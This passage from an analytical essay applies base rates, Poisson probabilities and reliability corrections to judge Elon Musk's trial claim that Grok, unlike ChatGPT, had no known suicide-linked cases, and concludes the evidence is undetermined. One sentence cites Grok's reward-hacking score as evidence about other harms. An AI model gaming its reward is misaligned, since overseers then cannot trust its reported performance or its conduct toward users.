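Because he was under oath, Musk probably did believe that he knew of no case involving Grok. His beliefs about safety more broadly are less clear. Part of his case against OpenAI was that becoming a conventional company had reduced its focus on safety. *On the stand, Elon Musk can't escape his own tweets* reports that at the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer got him to admit that all AI companies, including his own, face this risk. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*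 (2026) reports that he had also tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. He may have doubted that the record would help him, but most people in a lawsuit would try to exclude awkward evidence. We can therefore infer that Musk believed Grok was ahead on suicides, but not how far ahead he thought it was or whether he thought it was safer overall.

### Adjusting incident counts for numbers of users

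A service with more users will tend to have more known incidents, even if it is no more dangerous. The number to expect is

expected cases = cases per user × number of users

If cases are rare and independent of each other, the chance of having none at all is

chance of no cases = e^(−expected cases)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose that ChatGPT has had one known case for every 100 million users, and that Grok is exactly as dangerous but has only 50 million users. Grok should expect 0.5 cases, and it has a 61% chance of having none. So Grok would probably have a clean record even if it were no safer than ChatGPT.

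The same figures show how far an unbiased person should update. Suppose Musk had started by thinking it equally likely that Grok was harmless and that it was as dangerous as ChatGPT. After learning that there were no known cases, he should have raised the chance that Grok was harmless from 50% to 62%:

1 / (1 + 0.61) = 0.62

If he became nearly certain instead, he was overprecise.

The next table shows how the strength of the evidence depends on the number of users. Its last column uses the 3/n rule for scores of zero.

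| Users of a service with no known cases | Expected cases at 1 per 100 million | Chance of none | Highest plausible rate per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1 | 90% | 30 |
| 50 million | 0.5 | 61% | 6 |
| 100 million | 1 | 37% | 3 |
| 300 million | 3 | 5% | 1 |

With 50 million users, then, Grok could have a clean record whether it is harmless or six times as dangerous as ChatGPT.

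An observer can also do the calculation with only the number of ChatGPT cases and the relative size of the two services. If ChatGPT has k known cases and r times as many users as Grok, and the two are equally dangerous, the chance that every case involves ChatGPT is

(r / (r + 1))^k

For example, if ChatGPT had 16 times as many users and there were eight known cases, the probability that all eight involved ChatGPT by chance would be 62%. Chance would become a poor explanation at the usual 5% level only if there were at least about 50 cases, all involving ChatGPT.

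These figures also give an estimate of the actual gap. With eight cases among 800 million users, ChatGPT's true rate could be about 0.4 to 2 per 100 million, while Grok's could be anywhere from 0 to 6. Grok might therefore cause about 2 fewer deaths per 100 million users than ChatGPT, or 5 more. The user numbers and case count are only illustrative, and OpenAI and xAI would have to supply comparable figures to replace them. Even then, the range would stay wide as long as Grok had far fewer users and cases remained rare.

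### Correcting the count

The number of users is only a rough measure of how many chances a chatbot has had to do harm. ChatGPT had been available for about a year longer than Grok, so an observer should multiply users by time. If this raised the ratio from 16 to 24, the chance that all eight cases would involve ChatGPT would rise from 62% to 72%. The type of use matters too, because someone who asks only for help with spreadsheets adds a user but hardly any risk. The best denominator would be the number of conversations with people in distress, which only the companies could count.

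The count also includes only known cases. Families and lawyers may be more likely to check for ChatGPT conversations, because ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot and they have read about earlier lawsuits. If a Grok case were half as likely as a ChatGPT case to become known, the expected number of known Grok cases would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of none would rise to 78%.

Deciding which deaths count is harder still. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 5,000 of Grok's 50 million users would die this way each year even if Grok had no effect on anyone. Whether anyone links one of these deaths to Grok depends on who reads the person's conversations and what they count as a cause. The same problem affects the ChatGPT cases, so correcting for it could move the gap in either direction.

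The count also needs the same correction for noise as any test score. If chatbots' true rates have a mean and standard deviation of one case per 100 million users, a count based on 50 million users has a reliability of about 0.33. After correction, a measured lead of one case per 100 million users shrinks to about a third of a case per 100 million.

Finally, Musk chose which harm to compare. Suppose there are ten kinds of serious harm, and a small service can expect 0.5 known cases of each. By luck, it will have no known cases of about six of them, and its owner can cite any of the six. In the courtroom, both sides chose harms that suited them. Musk's lawyers wanted to ask about ChatGPT's role in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, while OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Grok had been trained on racist and sexist content, as Axios reported.

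Outside evidence on other harms is mostly bad for Grok, including its reward-hacking score and the sexual images that led regulators to investigate it. The OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, notes that both chatbots face scrutiny over user safety. None of this measures how Grok responds to someone who is suicidal, so it can't refute Musk's narrow comparison.

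### The verdict on Musk's claim

The verdict on the suicide claim is "undetermined". Musk may well have been right that no case involving Grok was known in September 2025, but that is very little evidence of which chatbot is safer for a person in distress. If he meant that Grok is safer overall, the evidence tends to support "no advantage".

Musk could answer that the lawsuits describe a specific fault in ChatGPT, its manipulative or emotionally intense conversations, and that dividing deaths by users doesn't comfort the families. A regulator with limited staff might also decide to look at ChatGPT first, because the total harm depends on the number of users as well as the risk to each one. But Musk was comparing how well the two companies look after their users, and the risk to each user is the right measure of that.

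If ChatGPT's rate is one case per 100 million users, Grok would need about 300 million users without a known case before its record became good evidence that it was safer. If ChatGPT's rate were really five per 100 million, 60 million would be enough. Giving both chatbots the same test would be quicker and wouldn't require anyone to come to harm. Clinicians could write long simulated conversations with people at risk, run them on both chatbots as the public uses them, and grade the replies without knowing which chatbot produced them.

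A single death linked to Grok would not show which chatbot is safer either. Grok's rate would then be two deaths per 100 million users, twice the rate assumed for ChatGPT, but even if the two were equally dangerous, there would be a 39% chance of at least one death linked to Grok. OpenAI would therefore have no better grounds for calling ChatGPT safer than Musk had for preferring Grok.
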